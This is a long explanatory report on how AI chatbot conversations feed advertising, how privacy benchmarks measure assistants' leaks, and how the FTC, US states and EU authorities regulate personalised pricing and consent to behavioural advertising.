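### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Companies and their critics often argue past each other because "your chats are private" can mean several things.

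| Claim | OpenAI's position | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations are not sold | It makes this promise | It shares other personal data with marketing partners |
| Advertisers do not see conversations | It makes this promise | Advertisers see messages that users send them through an advertisement |
| Conversations are not used commercially | It does not make this promise | Conversations help to select advertisements |

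OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August.

An advertiser may also learn something about a conversation without seeing it. According to the advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can describe the conversations in which their products might be relevant and add tracking codes to the links. A shoe shop could run one set of advertisements for people looking for cheap running shoes and another for people who want the best pair at any price, each with its own code. When a shopper clicks and buys, the shop could store the code with her name as a clue to her budget.

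The clue would be unreliable, because OpenAI treats these descriptions as hints and may show the advertisement in other conversations. There is no evidence here that shops do this, but the way the system works makes it possible, and a promise not to share conversations with advertisers does not prevent it.

### Meta AI

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken chats with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements and other content they see on its services. Fortune (2025) reported that this covered Meta AI on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and in Meta's smart glasses. Meta does not put advertisements in the chats themselves.

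Meta offered no way to opt out except to stop using the chatbot. It exempted the EU, the UK and South Korea, and promised not to use conversations from before the start date. It also excluded topics including health, religion, political views, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and trade union membership from advertising, according to MacRumors (2025) and MLex's *Meta to personalize ads, content based on user interactions with Meta AI* (2025). In December 2026 Zoltan found that there was still no opt-out and the same regions were exempt. Users can keep WhatsApp chats from affecting their Facebook feed by not linking the two accounts.

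Excluding topics works only as well as the software that identifies them. A question about morning sickness is clearly about health, but a request for loose-fitting dresses for the spring, a smaller car seat and a list of names may reveal the same pregnancy without mentioning it. Outsiders can't see how Meta would classify the second conversation.

On 30 October 2025, 36 privacy, civil rights and consumer groups asked the FTC to suspend Meta's AI chatbot advertising plan. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), they argued that a 2020 FTC order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of any new practice that uses personal data, and asked the FTC to say publicly whether it had reviewed such an assessment. They also called the plan deceptive, because people expect private chats to stay out of advertising, and unfair, because people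 cannot reasonably avoid the harm. They wanted Meta to get opt-in consent from adults and be banned from making money from minors' data.

The groups traced Meta's earlier disclosures and found that Meta had told people it might use their chats to train AI, but had not mentioned advertising until October 2025. Their point about secondary use is a good one, because people who had accepted AI training had not agreed to the use of their chats for advertising.

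The groups' claim of deception is weaker for conversations after 16 December, since Meta notified users by email and in its apps and excluded earlier chats. The groups answer that the notice was brief and that most people do not follow company announcements. Their claim of unfairness is also open to the objection that people can avoid Meta AI, although Meta has built it into apps they may need for other reasons. The letter predates the change, so it could not document any resulting harm.

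### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Other companies have made different choices. The table summarises Zoltan's check of the companies' own pages on 6 December 2026.

| Service | Advertisements in the chat or answer | Data that can influence advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI answers in Search | Yes, in English in 12 countries | The search and, with personalisation on, Google's advertising profile |
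| Google's Gemini app | No | Chats not used by default |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat and, with personalisation on, chat history, memories and other Microsoft data |
| Anthropic's Claude | No | None, under a pledge of February 2026 to stay free of advertising |

These positions may not last. Zoltan notes a 1 December report that Google was recruiting someone to bring advertisements to Gemini. Perplexity, by contrast, phased out its advertisements in late 2025.

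A company whose chatbot carries no advertisements may still use conversations commercially, for instance to improve the models it sells. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined this in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) by comparing the privacy policies of six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), using questions based mainly on California's privacy law.

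All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. King and colleagues wrote "appeared" because the policies often left out essential information, and these omissions might hide either good or bad practice. Policies also change quickly. OpenAI updated its 30 April US policy again on 18 May.

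### Trackers on chatbot websites

Researchers can sometimes check what companies do with user data by recording what a website sends to other companies. In October 2026 the Spanish research institute IMDEA reported testing nine chatbots this way. According to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026), six sent outside trackers the titles of chats or links to them. When users rejected cookies, 80.8% of the outside services remained active. Pages that users had shared from the chatbot Grok also sent TikTok a screenshot.

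A chat's title contains much less than the conversation, but a title like "Coping with a miscarriage" still reveals a lot. A company could truthfully promise never to sell chats to advertisers while the code on its website leaked the chats' titles. The test measures what leaves the browser, so it does not show whether the trackers' owners looked at the titles or what they did with them.

### Tests of assistants with memory

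An assistant with memory may also bring up a fact in the wrong setting, even without advertising. The shopper might want it to remember her divorce when it helps with her tax return, but not when it writes to her running club. Salha-Galvan and Xu, who distinguished the four leakage channels described earlier, therefore argue that tests should follow an assistant over many interactions. They cite two benchmarks, or standard tests, that have begun to do so.

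The first, *CIMemories* (2025), gives a model invented profiles with more than 100 facts about each person, then sets it tasks such as writing a message to someone. Each fact is necessary for some tasks and inappropriate to reveal in others. In the worst case, a model revealed 69% of the facts where it should not have. GPT-5's rate was only 0.1% after one task, but it rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. The model leaked different facts on different attempts, so a test with one request per person would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

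Telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem. They tended to share everything or nothing, and models that leaked less were often less useful. Salha-Galvan and Xu therefore want tests to measure privacy and usefulness together, since an assistant that forgets everything would pass a test of privacy alone.

*PrivacyBench* (2025) hides secrets in invented emails, chats and purchase records, then holds conversations with assistants that can search them. The assistants revealed secrets in up to 27% of conversations. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to about 5%, but the assistants' search tools still retrieved the secrets as often as before, so privacy depended entirely on the model not repeating them.

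According to Salha-Galvan and Xu, newer benchmarks, including *AgentLeak*, *PrivacyPeek* and *ToolPrivacyBench*, test what an assistant retrieves or passes to other software as well as what it writes. The same distinction applies to advertising, because a company's software may use a private fact from a past conversation to choose an advertisement without ever showing that fact on the screen. A test of the chatbot's answers would not detect this.

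All these tests use invented people and a particular set-up, so their rates do not estimate how often ChatGPT or Meta AI embarrasses a real user. GPT-5 is also no longer current. The tests do show that an assistant can identify a fact as private in one setting and reveal it in another.

### Whether people notice advertising in answers

OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It runs advertisements on separate systems and labels them, and by default the chatbot cannot see which advertisement appears below its answer. Zoltan points out that nobody outside the company can verify the promise. An auditor could compare answers to the same shopping questions on plans with and without advertisements, but a difference might only mean that OpenAI uses different models on those plans.

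Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, doubts that such promises will last. PPC Land reports that she compared the company's path to Facebook's early decisions about advertising and warned that commercial pressure would draw it further into advertising. OpenAI says it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. A March update to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that advertisements had had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed them, but gave no figures.

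An experiment by Brian Jay Tang and colleagues (2024), *GenAI Advertising*, suggests why the separation matters. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the advertising and preferred the answers that contained hidden advertisements.

ChatGPT does not display advertisements this way, so the result does not show that its users are being misled. It is better evidence of what could happen if companies moved advertising closer to the conversation. OpenAI has said that it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In September 2026 it began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), which cites Reuters. The shopper could learn from a label that a shoe company is paying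 for such an agent, but not which of its suggestions she would have received without the sponsorship.

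## Compulsory inquiries by regulators and new laws on personalised pricing

Companies choose what to put in their help pages and privacy policies, and outside auditors see only what reaches a customer's screen. Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, however, the FTC can order a company to answer written questions about its business and hand over documents, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to compel it.

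Since 2024 the FTC has used this power to study personalised pricing. State and city legislators have begun to restrict the practice without waiting for the results.

### What an order can obtain

In its first pricing study, the FTC asked companies that sell pricing tools for lists of their clients and copies of their contracts. It also asked for every internal study of how the tools affected consumers, prices, sales or revenue, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Outside auditors cannot get such records. The volunteers who compared Instacart prices could show that prices differed but not how the company had assigned them. A regulator can use an order to ask for the method.

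The public learns less than the FTC does because the agency must combine or anonymise what it publishes to protect trade secrets. Companies also supply the answers themselves, so a compulsory order works best when the FTC can check those answers against internal documents.

The FTC's 2024 report on social media and video streaming, *A Look Behind the Screens*, drew on information the agency had ordered from nine companies, including the owners of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. FTC staff found that the companies collected data about both users and non-users, obtained more from data brokers, and could keep much of it indefinitely. Users had little or no control over how automated systems used their data. Some companies did not erase everything when users asked them to. An outsider could hardly discover this, because a deleted account looks the same to its owner whether or not the company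 keeps the records. But the FTC sent the orders in December 2020, so the findings took nearly four years to appear.

### The tools that retailers can buy

In July 2024 the FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to send orders to eight companies: Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS and Task Software. These intermediaries sell pricing and marketing tools or advice to other businesses. The FTC chose them because they advertised their use of AI and customer information to target prices, according to the American Action Forum's *What the FTC Should Want to Know About "Surveillance Pricing"*. These companies are therefore useful for studying personalised pricing, but they are not a representative sample of the economy.

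FTC staff (2025) published their first findings the following January, using documents from all the companies except JPMorgan Chase and Task Software. They described three kinds of tool.

| Tool | What it can do | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Price targeting | Recommend prices for particular stores, times or buyers | An office supplies chain sets each store's prices by its local rivals and shows website visitors the prices at their nearest store |
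| Segmentation and profiling | Sort customers into groups for advertisements, coupons and promotions | A company sends discount codes for career services to "service veterans seeking jobs" |
| Search and ranking | Choose which products a customer sees first | A shop shows a new parent its more expensive baby thermometers |

The tools can use a customer's location, demographics and past purchases. They can also record whether she highlighted a product's name with her mouse, how far she scrolled, how much of a video she watched and what she left in her basket. A retailer could then infer that a customer who sorts products from cheapest to most expensive may be short of money, or that one who pays for fast delivery of infant formula may be in too much of a hurry to compare prices.

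Retailers often supply the customer data themselves and can add more from data brokers. They can also use this data to withhold a discount. In another of the staff's examples, a pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion because it expects them to buy anyway, and sends the discount codes to people who seem to be shopping there less.

### Why the findings do not measure how common it is

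Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, said the findings showed that "retailers frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices". The staff's document does not support "frequently". It mostly describes what the tools could do, and some of the tools set one price for a whole group of stores or produce quotes only for other businesses. Some of the companies disputed that their tools set individual prices.

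Staff counted at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies and online casinos. The count includes clients that used any of the intermediaries' tools, so it does not show how many charged different people different prices, or how often.

The FTC said it used only hypothetical examples because it had to protect the companies' confidential information. In one of them, a health company promotes stress-relief supplements to homeowners in an area that is flooding. A reader cannot tell whether this example is based on a real campaign or whether staff invented it to illustrate a feature.

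The financial claims are also hard to interpret. Several intermediaries said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed margin increases of 1–4%. A margin is the share of the selling price left after costs. A shop that sells a coat for $100 when its costs are $70 has a margin of 30%. It could reach 32% by raising the price to about $103 or by cutting its costs to $68, and customers would pay more only in the first case. The intermediaries also have a reason to advertise large gains.

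The FTC would need records of real sales to measure how common personalised pricing is. It could ask a retailer to draw 100,000 sales at random and recalculate each price without the customer's personal data. If 4,000 prices changed, personalisation would have affected 4% of the sampled sales, and the differences would show who paid more and by how much. They would not show what the retailer would charge if personalised pricing were banned, because it might then change the price it charges everyone.

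### The dissent and the word "surveillance"

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had voted for the study but opposed publishing its early findings. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) accused the Democratic majority of rushing to put out a press release before President Trump took office. He argued that publishing hypothetical examples instead of firm findings could damage trust in the FTC's studies and make companies less willing to cooperate.

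Ferguson's criticism of the evidence is fair, and the staff had warned that new information could make their findings out of date. But waiting also has a downside, as with the social media report, which took four years. Ferguson soon became the FTC's chair, and under him the agency still described the extent of personalised pricing as "not well understood" in August 2026.

Holyoak had also objected to calling the practice "surveillance pricing", because the term might suggest that it was always nefarious. American Action Forum, which opposes intervention, made the same complaint and thought the name might show the FTC had already reached its conclusions.

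"Personalised pricing" is a more neutral term than "surveillance pricing", but also a narrower one. *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, an FTC staff review of public sources, uses "surveillance pricing" to cover the collection of data and the choice of products a person sees, as well as the price. Maryland's law adds to the confusion by calling personalised prices "dynamic pricing", a term that usually means prices that rise and fall with supply and demand.

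### The orders of October 2026

Ferguson thought that the first study should have put its questions to the companies that set prices. The FTC (2026) did this on 28 October 2026, when it ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set or adjust prices, and whether people pay different amounts because of their personal data or membership of a loyalty scheme. Each company had 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so no reply was due before 12 December.

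Three of the nine have publicly denied personalising prices, according to ABC News' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026). Delta said it had never used, tested or planned a fare that targets customers with individual offers based on personal data. JetBlue said all its customers have access to the same fares. Walmart's chief executive had said in September that the company does not and will not base prices on people's income, shopping history or willingness to pay.

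Delta's denial is the broadest of these because it covers offers as well as prices. Walmart's covers only prices, and a company could truthfully say the same while sending some customers better coupons than others. Uber, Lyft and Instacart deny using personal data to set base prices but acknowledge using it in promotions. The answers will be most useful if they show what people paid after discounts.

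### Personalised pay for gig workers

The FTC also asked the ride and delivery companies how they decide what to offer their workers. James reports that the FTC said offers may vary according to opaque formulas, which might take into account how drivers use their phones or which offers they have accepted before. The FTC wants to investigate this suspicion and has not made a finding.

Personalised pay works like personalised pricing, except that the company estimates the least a driver will accept instead of the most a customer will pay. Suppose two rides each bring in $20, driver A will accept $9 and driver B wants at least $12. If the company has to make both drivers the same offer, it does best by paying $12 each and keeping $16. If it knows what each will accept, it still pays B $12 but pays A only $9, so it keeps $19 and A earns $3 less for being willing to accept less.

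The outcome changes if B wants at least $16. The company's best single offer is then $9, because it keeps $11 from A's ride, but would keep only $8 in total from both rides if it offered $16. B refuses the $9 and the second passenger has to wait. With personalised offers, A still earns $9, B takes the other ride for $16 and nobody is worse off. As with personalised prices, the harm depends on what the company would have done without the data.

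Drivers choose whether to accept an offer many times a day, which makes the use of their past decisions more troubling. A driver who accepts a few poor offers because rent is due could lead the software to send more of them, but waiting for better ones would mean losing income.

To test for this, outsiders would need many drivers to compare offers for nearly identical rides at the same moment, since distance and demand also affect pay. The companies already have a record of every offer, including those drivers refused.

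### Laws passed in the meantime

In *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum counted over 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026. The table compares the main rules, based on that review, Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, Wilson Sonsini's (2026) analysis of New York's laws, and Smalley's (2026) *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

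| Rule and status | Scope | Duty | Main exceptions or limits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York State disclosure law**, in force since 10 November 2025 | Prices an algorithm sets with a customer's personal data | Show a fixed notice | Does not cover prices set without the customer's own data | Up to $1,000 per violation |
| **New York State One Fair Price Act**, passed on 4 June 2026 but still unsigned in mid-November | Most goods and services | No personalised prices, and no collecting data to set them | Qualifying discounts and loyalty schemes; some insurance and credit | Up to $5,000, then up to $20,000 for each later violation, or the profit if greater |
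| **Maryland**, in force since 1 October 2026 | Untaxed food from large food shops and delivery services | No using personal data to charge an individual more | Promotions, loyalty schemes, subscriptions, cost differences | Civil penalties, after 45 days to correct the problem |
| **Connecticut**, from 1 July 2027 | Retailers and food delivery services; other businesses selling online | Retailers and delivery services: no personalised prices. Others: a notice if data raised the price | Posted discounts, loyalty schemes, cost differences | Action by the attorney general for an unfair trade practice |
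| **New Jersey**, from 1 August 2027 | Groceries, including household and pet products | No using personal data to vary prices | Public discounts and loyalty schemes with uniform terms; reasonable cost differences | Action by the attorney general, or private lawsuits for up to triple damages |
| **New York City**, passed by the council on 12 November 2026 | Goods and services sold to people in the city | No personalised prices | Transparent discounts and loyalty schemes | Up to $1,000 per violation |
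| **FTC policy statement**, proposed on 19 August 2026 | Markets where people reasonably expect everyone to see the same price | Disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis and with which data | Markets where individual prices are normal, such as insurance | None of its own; the FTC must prove that a company broke existing law |

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on the New York State bill. She could sign it on condition that the legislature amends it in 2027, but supporters fear that the amendments would weaken it. New York City's bill was awaiting the mayor's signature on 14 November and would take effect a year after becoming law, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026). In October, Seattle became the first US city to adopt such a ban.

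New York's notice to shoppers reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", which does not reveal whether they are paying more or less than other people. Connecticut's notice states that the company used the shopper's data to increase the price. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) points out that the FTC goes further than either state because it also wants companies to explain their reasons. The FTC has not promised that full disclosure will protect a company from enforcement.

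### Discounts and the problem of the normal price

The exceptions for discounts may matter more than the bans themselves. Suppose a supermarket wants loyal customers to pay $12 for coffee and everyone else to pay $10. It could set the price at $10 and charge loyal customers $2 extra, or get the same result by setting the price at $12 and sending everyone else a $2 coupon.

Maryland's law bars higher prices for individuals but exempts promotional offers, so it forbids the first method but probably allows the second. New Jersey's stricter law requires shops to publish the conditions for a discount and apply them uniformly, so a shop could not use a secret prediction of who needs a coupon. This closes the loophole but may also end some discounts that help people who could not otherwise afford a product.

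Sixteen state attorneys general have asked the FTC to regulate personalised pricing in food delivery, according to MediaPost's *State AGs Cracking Down On Customized Pricing*. They argued that giving people different discounts is the same as charging them different base prices, since companies do both to increase revenue.

Courts will face a related problem in New Jersey, whose law is the first of its kind to let customers sue. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how courts would calculate a customer's loss. If the supermarket had to charge everyone the same, it might choose $10, $11 or $12, so the loyal customer who paid $12 could have lost anything from $2 to nothing.

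### Ban, disclosure or neither

Supporters of a ban argue that no one should have to give up their anonymity to buy something. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that people find it "viscerally offensive" when a company estimates how much they will pay. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, treats the practice as one result of the wider collection of personal data. The Center for American Progress, in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), wants the FTC to limit harmful uses of data as well as require disclosure.

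The evidence that a ban on personalised prices would save people money is mixed, though people can object to losing anonymity whether or not they pay more. Personalised prices at ZipRecruiter would have left customers worse off as a group, although most would have paid less than under the most profitable single price. A study of a European ride service by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues found a similar pattern. *Fine Print for Every Price* (Gilman, 2026) reports that 62.5% of riders gained from personalised prices, average prices fell slightly and the number of rides rose by up to 7.6%. Riders still lost a little on average, because the company charged much more to those least likely to go elsewhere. A ban on those prices would therefore have made most riders worse off but protected a minority from larger losses.

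The case for a ban on grounds of cost is weak if that minority is mostly wealthy people in a hurry, but much stronger if it is people with no other way to get home. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said a major ride company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. That is one person's account, but the FTC could test it by asking for the company's pricing inputs.

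The case for disclosure depends on people being able to avoid personalised prices once they know about them. *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) suggests that they might browse privately, correct a mistake in their data or shop elsewhere. Because Congress has not given the FTC the power to ban personalised pricing outright, the statement relies on existing law. Under that law, a company deceives people if it leaves out something that would probably affect their decision. It treats them unfairly if it causes substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

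The FTC gives seven hypothetical examples that would raise concerns without proper disclosure, such as a hotel that charges more because a guest is travelling to a funeral and a grocer that charges more for milk because several children live in the house. In another, a retailer raises its online price when the customer is in its car park, which closely resembles what a television station found in Target's app. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors over its location-based prices, so prosecutors can sometimes use existing law against such practices.

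Some of the FTC's examples also show a weakness in relying on disclosure. A passenger with a medical emergency has little time to compare fares, even if the notice is clear. In less urgent cases, people may ignore a notice as they do cookie banners. They may also fail to see how to respond, like many people who rated films in the experiment by Bó and colleagues.

Disclosure might also work by embarrassing companies into charging everyone the same. The FTC cites research in which people judged prices based on their own data to be less fair than prices set for broad groups. Researchers could use New York's law to test for this effect on prices, by comparing retailers' prices there and in neighbouring states before and after November 2025. They could also count how many shoppers leave when they see the notice. If companies put the notice on every product to be safe, shoppers would learn very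 little from it.

Opponents of both approaches say regulators have not shown that there is a problem to solve. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the FTC that the agency lacked evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). American Action Forum says the FTC should intervene only against collusion or illegal data collection. It cites a 2018 paper in which the FTC and the Justice Department said personalised pricing alone was no reason to intervene.

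Gilman also disputes the FTC's claim that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. He is right that the studies the FTC cites do not establish a general trend, though in the ride study, using riders' histories to set prices lowered their total gains. He adds that disclosure burdens companies, which must work out what to say, and may lead customers to turn down offers that would have helped them.

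Opponents of regulation would need to show that competition keeps personalised prices down, for example by measuring how often customers who face a higher price find a lower one elsewhere. Online shoppers cannot see what other people pay, so the lack of public evidence does not show that personalised pricing is rare. Some opponents do not treat it as rare either, and American Action Forum describes airlines as a well-known example of companies that use browsing history to judge what a customer will pay. However, Delta and JetBlue deny personalising fares, and an earlier audit of 25 airlines' websites found no evidence of price discrimination.

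## European decisions on consent to personalised advertising

Most American rules on personalised pricing limit what a company can do with data it already holds, whereas the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis before it uses any personal data. Meta has relied on three legal bases for behavioural advertising since 2018, and regulators or courts have objected to each. The dispute is now about whether a platform can build its business on behavioural advertising if people have little real chance to refuse it.

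### Contract, legitimate interests and consent

The legal basis determines how much say a user has. If advertising is part of the contract, she can accept it or leave. If Meta relies on its legitimate interests, it can go ahead without asking unless her interests outweigh its own, and she has to object to stop it. If it relies on consent, it must wait until she agrees.

| Basis | When Meta relied on it | Argument for it | Main objection |
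|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | From 2018 to April 2023 | Personalised advertising is part of the service people sign up for | A social network can work without it |
| Legitimate interests | From April to November 2023 | Advertising pays for a free service | Users' rights outweigh Meta's interest |
| Consent | Since November 2023 | People can agree to advertising or pay to avoid it | The choice may not be free |

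Meta first wrote personalised advertising into its terms of service, so people accepted it by using Facebook. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems called this "not just unfair but clearly illegal", according to Computer Weekly. In January 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, fined the company €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, because behavioural advertising was not a core part of either service. According to the law firm William Fry, Meta changed its legal basis to legitimate interests that April, and then to consent after a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

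### What the Court decided in Meta v Bundeskartellamt

The ruling came out of a competition case. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Meta linking people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from other companies' websites and apps. Meta challenged this in court, and the German judges asked the CJEU for guidance on the GDPR. In July 2023 the CJEU (2023) confirmed that a competition authority can consider GDPR breaches when deciding whether a company has abused a dominant position. It also explained when each legal basis for processing personal data could apply.

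A company can rely on a contract to justify using personal data only if it could not provide the main service without that data. It is not enough for the data to be useful. A shoe shop needs a customer's address to deliver a pair of trainers, but does not need to know which news sites the customer reads. The Court thought Facebook could likewise offer a social network without personalised content, though it left the final decision to the German judges.

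The CJEU applied three tests for legitimate interests: the company must have a genuine interest, there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it just as effectively, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. The Court accepted that marketing can be a legitimate interest, but found that Meta failed the third test because people cannot reasonably expect a social network, even a free one, to use their data for personalised advertising without consent. It added that Meta monitored a large part of its users' online lives, which could make them feel constantly watched.

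The Court cited no survey to support its view of what people expect. Farronato and colleagues found that many people know about the practice. But the Court seems to have meant what people are entitled to expect, which a survey could not determine.

Lawyers disagree about which data this part of the ruling covers. The legal scholar Barczentewicz argues in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta's business?* that it covers only data from outside Facebook, so Meta might still use what people do on Facebook itself without their consent. The questions put to the Court support his reading, since they were about outside data and data from Meta's other services. The Court also accepted that people might more reasonably expect Facebook to use what they do on Facebook itself. But its conclusion about personalised advertising refers to the user's personal data in general.

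The Irish regulator took the stricter view in October 2024, when it fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing members' behaviour and targeting advertisements at them. It found that LinkedIn could not rely on contract or legitimate interests as a legal basis for doing this with data it had collected itself. LinkedIn had relied on consent to use data about its members from other companies, but the regulator found that this consent was not freely given, sufficiently informed, specific or unambiguous. The decision indicates how the Irish regulator, which is also Meta's main regulator, reads the law, but it does not bind the courts.

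### "If necessary for an appropriate fee"

If the other two bases fail, a platform needs consent, and the CJEU accepted that consent can be valid even on a dominant platform. It called dominance an important factor in judging whether consent is free, because people may feel unable to leave, and said the company must prove that it was. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary uses of their data without giving up the service. The platform must offer those who refuse an equivalent version, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

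In November 2023 Meta began to offer Europeans a choice between free accounts with personalised advertising and a paid subscription without advertisements, a model known as "consent or pay". Meta based the model on the Court's reference to charging an appropriate fee if necessary, but the Court had not explained when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate.

Three national regulators asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, whether people could freely consent under such a model. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) concluded that a large platform that offers only those two options will not obtain valid consent in most cases. The opinion set out four main tests.

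| Test | When consent may not be free | What a regulator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Detriment | Refusing costs too much or cuts people off from friends, work or information | The fee, and what people lose if they leave |
| Imbalance of power | People have no realistic alternative | Market position, number of users, how much people depend on the service |
| Conditionality | People must accept an unnecessary use of data to get the service | Whether the company offers an equivalent version without it |
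| Granularity | One click covers several purposes | The consent screens |

Most of the evidence on whether consent is freely given concerns the circumstances of the choice, not the user's state of mind. For example, a user whose running club organises its races in a Facebook group could move to another network, but the group would stay on Facebook. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) therefore gives weight to how many people use a platform and how much they would lose by leaving. It is particularly wary of services that built a large audience while free and later introduced a fee, as Meta did.

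The EDPB suggests a third option, a free version with advertisements that do not depend on a record of the person's behaviour. A platform could choose them by the subject of the page, or let people pick topics from a list. The EDPB does not require platforms to offer this, but says that doing so makes it much easier to prove that consent was freely given. It leaves the size of any fee to be decided case by case, so a company still cannot tell in advance whether its price is low enough.

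### The publishers' case

Many news publishers also ask readers to accept tracking or pay. They have a stronger argument than Meta on some of the tests, because a reader who dislikes one newspaper's terms can usually find similar news elsewhere without losing contact with friends. Publishers also argue that they have to fund their journalism and that no one is entitled to read it for free.

The EDPB limited its opinion to large online platforms, and several national regulators had already issued separate guidance for media companies. But the EDPB's reasoning is hard to confine to platforms. It held that consent is not freely given merely because another company offers a similar service without tracking, which weakens the argument that readers can go elsewhere.

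The strength of the financial argument depends on how much publishers would lose with less intrusive advertising. Marotta and colleagues estimate the loss at about 4%, while Johnson, Shriver and Du estimate it at 52%. These estimates are too far apart to show whether a free third option would cost publishers little or more than some could afford.

Publishers also compete with Meta for advertisers, so strict enforcement against Meta may help them. In November 2025 a Spanish court ordered Meta to pay digital media companies about $550 million after finding that Meta had gained an unfair advantage in selling advertisements by breaking the GDPR.

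### Why consent does not allow unlimited use

Even when a user consents, the GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits how much data a company can use, and for how long, to what its purpose requires. Schrems relied on this principle in a second case, *Schrems v Meta*, which concerned data about his sexual orientation.

Schrems said at a public panel discussion in Vienna in 2019 that he was gay, but he had never said so on his Facebook profile. Meta could identify his interest in the subject from his activity outside Facebook. When a website includes Facebook's "like" button, Meta receives the address of each page a person opens there, even if the person never clicks the button.

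In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), the CJEU ruled that a social network cannot combine and analyse for advertising all the personal data it obtains, without any limit on time or type of data. It also ruled that even if Schrems had made his sexual orientation public by mentioning it, this did not allow Meta to collect other information about it and use that to choose his advertisements.

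The Court did not say how long Meta can keep data for advertising. A company could argue that it needs several years of records because they improve its predictions, though Meta's own research found only a small gain from longer histories. A regulator would have to decide whether such a gain makes the extra data necessary. In *CJEU* (2024), the privacy group noyb describes the ruling as "massively limiting" the use of personal data for advertising. That may prove right, but the ruling sets no time limit and does not list which data are permitted, so its effect depends on how regulators apply it.

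### The €200 million decision

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, a more direct way to challenge Meta's model. The Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest platforms. A gatekeeper needs a person's consent to combine their data from different services, and must offer those who refuse consent an alternative that is less personalised but equivalent. The alternative may be worse only where that is a direct result of using less data.

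On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that the Commission found "consent or pay" did not give people the specific choice the DMA requires. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* reports that the Commission also found people could not freely consent to the combination of their data. The fine covers March to November 2024, when people could only consent or pay.

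According to Barczentewicz, the Commission reasoned that the DMA allows a less personalised service to show duller advertisements when this results from Meta knowing less about the user. A subscription fee, however, is a condition for using the service, not a drop in quality caused by having less data. On this reasoning, if Meta lets people who agree to have their data combined use Facebook free, it cannot charge those who refuse.

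Meta (2025) defends the choice between a subscription and free access with personalised advertising as an established business model and a valid form of consent under EU law. Meta's best support for this is the Court's phrase about an appropriate fee. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* also identifies a tension, because Meta's model builds directly on that phrase. Barczentewicz, in *Discussing the European Commission's Meta (“pay or consent”) decision with Eric Seufert*, suggests that the Commission treated the "specific choice" as a separate requirement partly to get around the Court's wording.

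The objection is weaker against the first of the Commission's two grounds, because the Court was interpreting the GDPR and its remark does not settle whether a different law allows a fee. But the second ground was that people had not validly consented, and there the Commission had to apply the GDPR's standard. Meta has appealed against the decision.

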